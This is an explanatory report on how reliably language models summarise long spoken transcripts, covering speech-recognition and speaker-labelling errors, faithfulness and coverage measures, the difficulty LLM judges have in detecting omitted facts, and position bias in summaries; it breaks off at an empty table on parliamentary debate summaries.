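# How reliably language models summarise and reason over long spoken transcripts

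## What a spoken transcript contains and how a model turns it into a summary

A spoken transcript is a written record of people talking, with labels that show who said what. Speech-recognition software usually produces it, and large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, increasingly condense it into meeting minutes, clinical notes, or digests of debates and company earnings calls. According to ABC News in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an AI notetaker records and transcribes a conversation and can deliver a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long call ends. An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the audio of a medical consultation.

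*Summarizing Speech*, a survey by Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues (2025), defines speech summarisation as condensing spoken content while preserving the essential information. Many systems work as a cascade, in which one program turns the audio into text and a second summarises the text. A summary can therefore be wrong because the transcript was wrong or because the second program misreported a correct transcript, and someone who sees only the summary cannot tell which.

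### An invented meeting

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and a chair spend an hour planning a launch. Early on, Ana says a price quote was "I think around forty thousand, don't hold me to that". In the middle, Ben mentions that legal has not signed off, and the conversation moves on. Later, Ben gives the launch date as "the 12th, actually no, the 19th". The chair asks whether Ben's team has enough staff, Ana replies that they have been under a lot of pressure, and nobody asks again.

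In the model's summary, also invented, the quote is 40,000, launch is on the 12th and staffing is confirmed. The summary leaves out legal. It is short, clear and plausible, and a colleague who missed the meeting would have no reason to doubt it.

### How talk differs from prose

Spoken transcripts lack the headings and edits that help readers follow a written report. Li, Chen and colleagues noted in *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (2021) that speech also has no topic sentences, that speakers break off and backtrack or never finish a thought, and that several people may be making different points at once. Speakers also drop a subject and return to it half an hour later with a different answer. Retkowski and colleagues add that the important information is scattered across turns, among filler and repetition.

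Decisions are easy to miss in a transcript because people need to state them only once. At 180 words a minute, an hour of talk contains about 10,800 words, and Ben's remark about legal takes up perhaps ten of them. In *Learning About Meetings*, Kim and Rudin (2013) found tentative evidence that software can detect when a key decision is taking place from the local dialogue acts alone, meaning what people are doing with their words at that moment, such as proposing or agreeing. If that is right, all the evidence of a decision can sit in a short stretch of talk, and a summary that skips that stretch may miss the decision entirely.

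Linguists call the hesitations and restarts of ordinary talk disfluencies. They include filled pauses ("uh", "um"), repetitions, false starts, and self-repairs, in which speakers replace what they have just said. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) counted between 31 and 111 disfluencies per speaker in five-minute samples from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester in England.

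Whether disfluencies such as fillers, repetitions and false starts reach the transcript depends on the software. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) describe systems that tend to remove them because they learned from cleaned text. But *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that two strong speech recognisers, one of them OpenAI's Whisper, left them in when transcribing conversations in Indian languages.

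Losing an "um" usually does little harm to the facts, but losing a self-repair can do more. Züfle and colleagues collected human translations, into eight languages, of 80 disfluent excerpts from English telephone conversations, and tested machine translation on the same excerpts. False starts and self-repairs caused most of the loss in quality. When a system failed to preserve a disfluency, it usually left it out. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), which tests models that respond to spoken requests, found that fillers and pauses did little damage, with scores averaging around 0.90, but that a common failure was to fix on a false start and never reconcile it with the request that followed. A model that treated Ben's date this way would keep the 12th. Neither benchmark tested summaries, so the results make the error in this invented example plausible but don't show how often such errors occur.

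A transcript also leaves out the speaker's tone. Rhythm, emphasis and intonation carry meaning, and Retkowski and colleagues note that pipelines built on speech recognition often lose them. They cite an experiment in which people who summarised from the recording wrote more selective and more factually consistent summaries than people who worked from the transcript. If Ana sounded tired or evasive about staffing, the chair could hear it, but the transcript would not show it.

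### From audio to summary

Speech recognition software first works through the audio in short windows, 30 seconds in Whisper's case, and outputs probable words for each. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words it substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript.

That rate varies widely from person to person. Wormald and Harrington used clean recordings of one speaker at a time, and the error rate still ran from 3% for the best-transcribed man to 32% for the worst, or about one error for every three words. The average was just under 10%. The number of disfluencies did not explain the spread. Their recogniser, a variant of Whisper built to keep disfluencies, transcribed 93% of filled pauses correctly but only 30–56% of repeated and broken-off words. The man with the most disfluencies mostly said "uh" and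 "um", and his transcript was about average. The worst-transcribed man broke off words, spoke fast and articulated loosely.

Distant microphones and people talking over each other make transcription errors more common. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the CHiME challenges, in which research teams compete to transcribe conversations recorded from across a room. Even the best systems had error rates above 30% on recordings of dinner parties.

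Speaker labelling, or diarisation, decides which voice said which words. The software groups stretches of audio that sound like the same person and gives each group a label such as "speaker 2". Matching a label to a real name takes further information, such as a voice sample. Labelling is hard when people talk over each other, which is common. About 30% of the speech overlaps in the office meetings that Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) used as a test in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*. They scored commercial services on the words alone and then again with a penalty for words under the wrong speaker. AssemblyAI and Deepgram both had an error of about 32% on words alone, but with the penalty AssemblyAI's rose to 37% and Deepgram's to 55%. The three researchers did the work at Foyer, whose own system was in the comparison. They also explain that a missing word loses a fact, whereas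 a word under the wrong label can attribute a commitment to the wrong person. In a medical consultation, the same error can turn a symptom that the patient reported into a finding by the clinician, according to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026).

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify who was responsible for each action item in a meeting. The researchers, who work at the meeting-notetaker company Otter.ai, generated 570 hours of artificial meetings so that they would know the exact answers. From audio alone, a combination of Google's Gemini models got about 10% of the words wrong and recovered 96% of the numbers, but named the right owner for only 7% of action items. A combination of OpenAI models got 16% of the words wrong but named the right owner for just under half of the items. When the systems also had slides, emails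 and voice samples, they named the right owner for 63% and 69% of items respectively. Much of the difficulty is therefore that a recording alone often does not reveal who each speaker is.

The summarising model can confuse speakers even when the transcript labels them correctly. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a recorded design meeting, in which the summary named the wrong participant as the one who questioned the look of a double curve. Such mistakes arise when several people discuss one topic and the summary fails to keep their positions separate.

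The language model receives the labelled text together with an instruction, such as a request for decisions and action items. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In 2021 this limit dictated the whole design for Li and colleagues, who had transcripts of roughly 3,900 to 9,200 words and summarising models that accepted between 60 and 128 words. Leading models now accept hundreds of thousands of words, so an ordinary meeting fits in one pass. Even then, a passage's place in the transcript may affect how well the summary reports it, which is known as a position effect.

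The alternative is to split the transcript into chunks. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk, then summarises the summaries, and repeats this until one text remains. Where the cuts fall matters. If a cut falls just after Ben says "the 12th", the first chunk gives the 12th as the launch date, and the second opens with a correction but doesn't include the date being corrected. At best, the model then receives two summaries with different dates and has no transcript to check them against. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a remedy in which the system retrieves relevant passages from the source at each level and supplies them alongside the summaries or instead of them.

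### Faithfulness and coverage

Two ratios describe how well a summary reports its transcript.

- **Source faithfulness** = summary claims that the transcript supports ÷ all summary claims
- **Coverage** = important transcript facts that appear in the summary ÷ all important transcript facts

The invented summary makes three claims. The transcript contradicts the date of the 12th and does not support the claim that staffing is confirmed. The figure of 40,000 is debatable because Ana did give that number, but as a guess she asked people not to rely on. A lenient grader accepts it and scores faithfulness at 1/3, or 33%, while a strict grader scores it at zero. For coverage, suppose four facts matter: Ana's rough figure, the missing legal sign-off, the 19th, and the staffing question that got no direct answer. The lenient grader finds one of the four in the summary, or 25%, and the strict grader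 finds none.

A summary can score high on one ratio and low on the other. A summary that consists only of "Launch is on the 19th" has a faithfulness of 100% and a coverage of 25%. Adding "Legal has not signed off" to the flawed summary raises both of the lenient grader's scores to 50%, even though all of the summary's errors remain.

Someone also has to decide which facts are important and what counts as one claim. *UniSumEval* (2024) had language models propose the key facts and people check them. It measures coverage (called completeness) as the share of those facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and it measures faithfulness sentence by sentence. Counting sentences instead of claims can change the result. If the flawed summary put its three claims in one sentence, the lenient grader's 33% would drop to zero.

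Both ratios compare the summary with the transcript and not with the recording, so neither registers a word that the recogniser got wrong.

### How transcription errors reach the summary

*Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of simulated medical consultations in African-accented English. Nine language models summarised each consultation from a human transcript and from a Whisper transcript. Whisper got about 24% of the words in the medical conversations wrong. OpenAI's o1 model acted as LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, and checked each summary for details such as symptoms, diagnoses and treatment. The researchers reported that scores averaged 2 to 5 points lower out of 100 with the machine transcripts. GPT-4o fell from 72.9 to 71.0 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 69.4 to 62.4, while two other small models,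 Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3-mini, did not fall. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary, showed no significant difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the medical conversations averaged only 725 words.

An error in almost every fourth word therefore harmed the summaries surprisingly little, and Cornell and colleagues found an even weaker effect in office meetings from the CHiME challenges. Their error rate also counts a word as wrong if it is attributed to the wrong speaker, and by that measure the competing teams' transcripts ranged from about 11% to about 70%. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote summaries of around 200 words from each transcript, and GPT-4o graded them against the correct transcript. Most differences in ratings between the systems fell within one standard error. The ratings dropped appreciably only for artificial transcripts from which the researchers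 had randomly deleted half the words.

Transcription quality may still matter. These meetings averaged about six minutes, a tenth the length of Ana and Ben's, and across 1,760 pairings of a system with a meeting, worse transcripts did go with lower ratings, at a moderate correlation of −0.51. In a more telling test, the researchers kept every word but shuffled the speaker labels at random. The ratings did not drop appreciably, even though the prompt had asked for a summary that made clear who said what. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that a summary names the right speakers.

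Part of the robustness is real, because a model can often work out the intended word from context. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a pilot study of medical lectures in Korean and English, the recogniser wrote "Annihilation" in a lecture on anthrax, and a model that rewrote the transcript restored "Inhalation". But rewriting also introduced new errors. It changed preventing hypokalaemia (too little potassium) to preventing hyperkalaemia (too much), and added ibuprofen to a discussion that had never mentioned it.

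Context doesn't help a model correct a wrong word that makes as much sense as the right one. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed background noise into recordings of 272 simulated consultations and used the same model to write all the notes. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%. An LLM judge checked the notes against a list of physician-checked facts, and the share it rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Examples from the noisy transcripts show how a few wrong words can make a note unsafe. One transcript changed the duration of a patient's pain from two hours to two days. Another changed the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb to three or four steps, and a third dropped the "don't" from a patient's statement that "I don't see" a larger rash.

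The three experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. A grade for overall quality averages over everything in a summary, so one wrong date among ten correct statements barely changes it. Jiang and colleagues instead told their judge to mark a note down for a single serious deviation. Word error rate can also hide serious errors, because it counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "don't". Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, therefore asked clinicians to rate transcription errors by how much they would change a reader's understanding of the patient's condition. In the invented meeting, a recogniser that dropped the "not" from Ben's remark would have made one error in about 10,800 words, but a summary faithful to that transcript would report that legal had signed off.

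## Omitted details and why they are hard to detect

The invented summary of Ana and Ben's meeting leaves out that legal had not signed off. This is an omission because the fact is in the transcript, is missing from the summary, and matters for the summary's purpose. The meeting was about planning a launch, so a colleague who relied on the summary could unknowingly announce a date without legal's approval.

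The colleague would see the same gap if it had a different cause. If the chair had asked only for a list of price quotes, leaving out legal would have been appropriate, and nothing would need fixing. If Ben had told Ana about legal in the corridor, the fact would never have entered the transcript, and someone who was in the corridor would have to supply it. If the software had passed only the first ten minutes to the model, the model could have reported everything it received and still missed Ben's remark, and the settings would need changing.

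### Compression, truncation and things nobody said

Every summary leaves out most of what people said. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization*, measured this in QMSum, a standard collection of business, academic and parliamentary meetings. Its test transcripts average about 10,400 words, and the human-written reference summaries average 65 words, or 0.62% of the source. At that ratio, Ana and Ben's hour would get 67 words. That is enough to include Legal's missing sign-off, but not every fact that somebody might later need. An omission count therefore means little without the summary's permitted length.

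Models also compress transcripts more as meetings get longer. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, summarised QMSum transcripts in one pass, its summaries averaged 163 words, and for transcripts above 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) they were less than 1% of the source's length. An LLM judge also rated these summaries lower for relevance. Ryu and colleagues propose splitting the transcript into overlapping segments, writing five candidate summaries of each, and searching for the combination that the model itself rates highest. The resulting summaries averaged 487 words, and their ratings held up on the longest meetings. However, the search and the final grading used the same four criteria, including relevance, so the method was in effect optimised for the criteria used to grade it. The ratings also don't count missing facts, so they are only indirect evidence that the longer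 summaries omit less.

Truncation is harder to notice. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) describes a course assistant that summarised 35 thermodynamics lectures and listed the students' questions. The program that ran the model had a default context window of 2,048 tokens, but a lecture transcript had about 13,000, so the model received only about the first 15% of each lecture, with no warning. Its output was often tidy and plausible but bore little relation to the lecture, and some of it was invented, including exam problems. The only outward sign was that an analysis took about two seconds instead of a minute. Increasing the window to 16,384 tokens solved the problem. In Ana and Ben's meeting, the same fault would have left the model with only the first nine minutes.

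A third kind of gap appears when evaluators compare a model's note with one written by someone who was in the room. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 45 rehabilitation sessions in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*. They split the therapists' notes into 862 claims, and five language models voted on whether the transcript supported each one. The models judged 475 (55%) unsupported. Therapists had watched a patient walk, or measured the distance, without saying the result aloud.

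Drafts by the open model Qwen3-235B contained 64% of the therapists' claims that the transcript supported and 17% of the rest. Where all five voting models agreed on the label, the figures were 81% and 8%. So the model omitted between about a fifth and a little over a third of the content that the therapist had thought worth writing down and that the model could have reported. The overall score is much lower, at about 39% of the therapists' claims, because it also counts claims that the transcript didn't support.

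### How much summaries leave out

Evidence from meetings is thinner. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (Kirstein, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAME, a set of 800 artificial meetings in which copies of GPT-4o play participants discussing Wikipedia articles. Four models summarised 30 real meetings from QMSum and 60 from FAME, half of them in English and half in German. On a five-point scale where lower is better, the median omission score was 3 for every model on QMSum and 4 for every model on FAME. One likely reason for the worse scores on FAME is that its participants rely on what others have already said instead of repeating it. Human raters scored the difficulty this causes at 4 out of 5 for FAME and 0 for QMSum.

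These scores show that omission gets worse when meaning is spread across turns, but they don't measure how often it happens. The prompt capped each summary at 250 tokens, fewer than 200 words, while meetings in FAME averaged about 6,200 words, so the cap caused some of the omissions. The models date from early 2025 or before. The scores also came from a metric that relies on language models, which are poor at noticing omissions.

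In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for exhaustive reviews, so a need for brevity could not explain omissions. The sources were ten recordings of talks, lectures, panels and meetings, lasting 26 to 85 minutes, and ten papers given as page images. GPT-5.4 listed about fifty facts from each source and checked which ones the review contained. When Gemini worked directly from the recording or images in a single call, its reviews covered about two-thirds of the facts.

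When the researchers asked the model only to transcribe the same sources, its transcripts contained 99.7% of what its reviews had dropped, so mishearing does not explain the omissions. They then had it write a second review from its own transcript alone. For a 42-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the review written directly from the source missed 19 of 51 facts and made 13 unsupported claims, while the review written from the transcript missed 2 and made 3. Across all 21 tests, two of which used the Karpathy talk, coverage rose by an average of 12 percentage points and unsupported claims fell by about four per review. The second reviews still missed roughly a fifth of the facts.

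In an experiment on eight of the tests, raising the model's reasoning budget to its maximum barely changed average coverage, because the model spent the extra reasoning on planning the review. Asking for a transcript and then a review in a single response usually worked less well than using two calls. Either the review was shorter or the transcript left no room for it. Li and Shi conclude that a model cannot take in a long source, reason about it and write a full account in one response.

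On very long papers, the second pass ran out of space for its review. Reviewing the transcript in chunks raised coverage of one paper from 78% to 94%. A model without access to the original could also fill gaps from memory. For example, Claude expanded a mention of "Reference 2 (Cotter)" into the number and 1965 date of a real report that was not in the source.

For meeting notes, this finding matters mainly for products that send audio straight to one model, because a cascade already works in two passes and so has most of the benefit. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same model produced both the first-pass transcripts and the reference transcripts used to make the fact lists. A check with independent transcription also suggested a gain, but it covered only four sources.

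### A benchmark of notes with one fact missing

The usual automated check for omissions is an LLM judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges notice facts missing from clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Several audits of AI scribes have found that omission is the most common error in such notes. The researchers work at Composo and build commercial evaluation tools.

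The test required notes that were certain to lack a known fact. Public collections pair transcripts of simulated consultations with reference notes by clinicians, and evaluators often treat those notes as the right answer. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these notes against their transcripts, 53 from a British collection and 45 from an American one. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American notes. In the British set, 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. The next most common were outright errors, followed by tentative remarks that the note presented as definite.

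The audit checked whether facts from the transcript reached the note. A good clinical note can leave many of them out, so some of the missing facts reflect compression rather than bad note-writing. But the audit graded a third of the British discrepancies as critical. Whatever the reason for a gap, a note with gaps is a poor reference for grading AI summaries, because a summary that omits the same fact will still match the note.

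The researchers therefore built their own answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks looked for errors in the list. In a trial on consultations for which people had already written fact sheets, the lists that passed these checks recovered 646 of 650 facts.
2. The researchers repaired the reference note against the list, which gave them a "clean" note.
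3. They deleted one fact from a copy of the clean note, or added or altered one.
4. A panel of models checked that a deleted fact had really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely from a note was surprisingly hard. The panel rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place.

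The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed and a clean version of the same note. The flaw is an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the 500 pairs. The measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed version below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

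Eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times.

That result is expected for the four designs whose instructions covered only faithfulness, because deleting a fact doesn't make any remaining statement unfaithful. The other four also covered whether anything important was missing, so their scores of only 0.54 to 0.63 are more informative.

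Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because outside a benchmark nobody has a clean version of the same note for comparison. Judging one note at a time, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Another design caught 42% of the flawed notes but also flagged 32% of the clean ones. A Gemini-family judge showed the same gap between the two kinds of error, but one of its designs caught about 20% of omissions with fewer than 4% false alarms, so performance on single notes depends partly on the model.

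### An absence gives the judge nothing to point at

A machine judge can detect an invented allergy in a note by searching the transcript for support and finding none. When the note leaves out a real allergy, there is no sentence to check, so the judge must first identify the allergy as something the note should include. Fox and colleagues explain their results this way. They also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that the greater difficulty with omissions is specific to machine judges.

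Evidence from outside medicine suggests that models find missing text harder to detect than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to software code. This should have been easier than finding omissions in a summary, because the rest of the copy was word for word the same. The best of 14 models scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86% on code.

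Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one piece of text to another. Attention works by matching against a key for each piece of text, so a deleted line leaves nothing to match. To test this, they replaced each deleted line with a visible placeholder, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are dated. Placeholders also cannot help with a real summary, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing.

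More recently, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested meeting summaries in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They made 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other did not. They then asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether each summary had an omission. Its answers separated the two kinds with a score of 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-14B is a small open model, and stronger ones may do better, but the result suggests that the clinical finding extends to meetings.

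The researchers' own method changes the fact in the transcript and measures how much less probable the summary becomes, rather than asking the model for an opinion. Changing Ben's remark to "legal has signed off" should make a summary much less probable if it includes the fact that legal hasn't signed off, and hardly affect one that never mentions legal. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 across four models. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities, and the scores fell to about 0.6 once the researchers subtracted that effect, so much of the signal came from matching words rather than meaning. The method also requires someone to identify the fact first, which is the hard part.

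However, one result suggests that models can sometimes find omissions. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a reviewing model found 94.8% of the decisions missing from a design document when it had access to the conversation behind the document, and 62.4% when it did not. Design documents have a fairly predictable structure, so a reviewer can often guess which decisions one should contain, whereas nothing in the structure of a launch summary would suggest a remark about legal. These figures are also detection rates, so they cannot be compared with paired scores or with single-note rates at a fixed level of false alarms.

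### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues first tried changing what the judge checked, how it answered and how many times they asked, and they had an optimiser rewrite the prompt. None of these changes produced a usable detector at the judges' normal settings. One judge came from Composo's own products, and its prompt included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line did not improve detection, which went from 16% to 13%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes.

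What helped was to replace the question "is anything missing?" with a list of smaller questions that each have something to point at. The researchers' pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how serious it would be to lose each remaining fact.
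3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there. A further check reviews the facts it could not find.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

In the invented meeting, the first step should list "legal has not signed off", the second should grade it critical, and the third should fail to find it in the summary. The flag would then include the missing fact. But if the model omits Ben's ten words from the list in the first step, no later step can recover them.

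The other successful method puts the same procedure into a single prompt. The optimiser had written this prompt during the earlier search, but it had performed poorly because the judge could not reason before answering. With a reasoning budget, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower and took the majority verdict of three runs. They tested both methods on the same 293 notes with omissions and 112 clean ones.

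| | Step-by-step pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more notes with omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much, but it only flags a note for rereading, while the pipeline shows the user what to look for. Both miss more than half of the notes with an omission, so a note that passes may still lack something important.

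Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts, not the list. On a held-out part of the benchmark, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.57. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one score raised this to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Extra reasoning also helped the one-score judge, but even with the list it reached only 0.70.

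Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score can also hide omissions, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes scored 95.3% and flawed notes 92.9%. Flagging any note that lacked even one critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as applying a threshold to the average, using the same verdicts and with no more false alarms.

The pipeline could have an unfair advantage on this benchmark because the researchers also built the benchmark by first listing facts from the transcript. A simpler list-and-check recipe, with its own prompts and a different model making the list, did about as well on paired discrimination, which partly addresses this concern. A physician who did not know which method had produced which verdict sided with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes, but that physician is one of the paper's authors. No independent clinician has yet labelled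 the omissions, so the detection rates hold for this benchmark but may not hold elsewhere.

#### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when the note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. Of the benchmark's 57 such cases, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate.

It is debatable whether the methods are wrong here. If coverage counts a fact that appears anywhere in the summary, nothing is missing. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who checks only the examination section would miss a result that appears only in the assessment. Similarly, a meeting summary might leave legal off its list of blockers but mention waiting for approval in the closing paragraph. This is better described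 as misplacement than as omission, and Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, which they have not yet tested.

#### Results on real notes

Real notes are less complete than the benchmark's clean ones, so neither method's settings carried over well. The researchers tested both methods on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion census of three commercial AI scribes. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 notes and found no problem in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. The pipeline named the omitted fact in 34 of the 45 notes it flagged that had confirmed omissions, judging by matching words.

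The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at spotting invented content, with a paired discrimination of 0.66. An invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list, so checking the list will not reveal it. The method therefore needs a separate check for faithfulness.

#### From finding omissions to repairing them

Hossain and colleagues used a similar list to repair notes instead of flagging them. A model extracted clinical concepts from the transcript, compared them with the draft note, and received each missing concept with up to two passages that mentioned it. It then added a sentence for each concept that the passages supported. For three open models, the share of transcript-supported claims in the notes rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Claims that the transcript did not support rose by about 2 points or less, which is consistent with the method recovering dropped content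 and not just making notes longer.

The gain was about one recovered claim per note. The revisions added 4,703 claims that had not been in the drafts, and a judge found support in the transcript for only three-quarters of them. The rest may be inventions, or the judge may have missed the support in a long transcript. The lists contained only 8–15% of the clinical concepts in the therapists' notes. Many of the other concepts were never spoken, but the method could not restore anything that its list had left out.

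## Whether the beginning, middle or end of a transcript is reported best

Ben mentioned legal in the middle of the meeting. The model may have left the remark out because it was short and nobody followed up on it, or because of its position in the transcript. If position was the reason, the summary would have included the same ten words if Ben had said them in the first or last few minutes.

Primacy bias is better coverage of the beginning of a transcript, and recency bias is better coverage of the end. When a model covers both ends better than the middle, researchers describe the middle as neglected or "lost", and a graph of coverage against position is U-shaped.

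Uneven coverage can have causes other than position. A chair may open with the agenda and close by listing decisions, and a good summary would draw heavily on both. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that key information in meeting transcripts tends to be at the beginning and end. If someone gives the launch date as the 12th and a later remark corrects it to the 19th, reporting the 19th isn't recency bias. The clearest test of position is to move the same content elsewhere in the transcript and see whether the summary changes.

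### Newer dates and late errors

In research on search engines, "recency bias" can also mean a preference for documents with newer dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 search results by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, from the oldest for the top result to the newest for the bottom one, and had the models rank the list again. The top ten became up to 4.78 years newer on average. Any change in which results made the top ten would have made it newer, because it started with the oldest dates. In a more convincing test, the researchers took two equally relevant passages and gave an old date to the one the model had preferred and a new date to the other. Up to 25% of choices flipped on average. The passages stayed in the same order, so position did not cause the flips. Everything in a single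 meeting has the same date, so this preference could matter only when a model combines several meetings.

Errors can also be more common near the end of the model's own output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported the facts in each. For Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the scores from first to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the late decline is not inherent to summarising. The researchers suspect that a model increasingly attends to what it has already written instead of to the source. Llama's attention shifted this way towards the end of a summary, while Mistral-7B's did not, and Mistral's summaries mostly lacked the late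 decline.

When a summary follows the order of the meeting, its last sentences describe the last topics. Errors in those sentences could arise because the model reports the end of the meeting poorly or because it makes more errors towards the end of any summary. Asking for the topics in reverse order would separate the two explanations. If the errors stayed in the last sentences, which would now describe the start of the meeting, the cause would be their position in the summary.

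### How to measure a position effect

Suppose a summary covers 80% of the important facts in the first third of a transcript, 50% in the middle third and 78% in the last. Two simple measures describe this pattern:

- **Directional bias** = coverage of the end − coverage of the beginning = 78 − 80 = −2 points
- **Middle gap** = coverage of the middle − average coverage of the two ends = 50 − 79 = −29 points

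A negative directional bias means the model reports the beginning of the transcript better than the end (primacy), and a positive one means the reverse (recency). Here the bias is close to zero even though the model missed half of the middle, so someone who looked only at this number would wrongly conclude that the model covered the whole transcript evenly.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a version of each measure. For directional bias, it weights each position from −1 for the first to +1 for the last, adds up the weighted coverage, and divides by total coverage. This formula gives −2 ÷ 208, or about −1%, for the example.

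With more than a few positions, researchers can fit a curve instead. If *x* runs from 0 at the start of the transcript to 1 at the end, the curve through the three figures above is

coverage = 80 − 118*x* + 116*x*²

The linear coefficient of −118 describes only how steeply coverage falls at the very start of the transcript, so it does not by itself show extreme primacy. The squared term cancels almost all of that fall by the end. The sum of the two coefficients, −2, is the difference in coverage between the end and the beginning, which is the directional bias. A positive squared coefficient means that the curve bends upwards, as a U does, though its lowest point need not be in the middle.

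### Who gets into a summary of a parliamentary debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on long discussions with many speakers. It covers 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total, or about 25 per debate. Five models summarised each debate twice, once from the official English version and once from the original multilingual transcript.

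The researchers needed a score for each speaker, because ordinary measures barely notice when a summary gives an opinion to the wrong person. In their invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, BERTScore gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and only 0.62 to a fair paraphrase. They therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. A model summarised the debate.
2. A different model, Qwen3, read only the summary and reconstructed what each speaker had argued.
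3. BERTScore compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

A speaker scores zero if the summary ignores them. Even a good summary scores below 1 because it is shorter than the speech and worded differently. The faithful summary of the doughnut debate scored 0.77. Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve, with a linear and a squared term, to the logit of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The table shows their coefficients for summaries written in one pass, then the scores these imply for the first, middle and last speakers. The final column gives the corresponding scores for the two-level method described below.

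| Model | Linear | Squared | One pass: first, middle, last | Two-level: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
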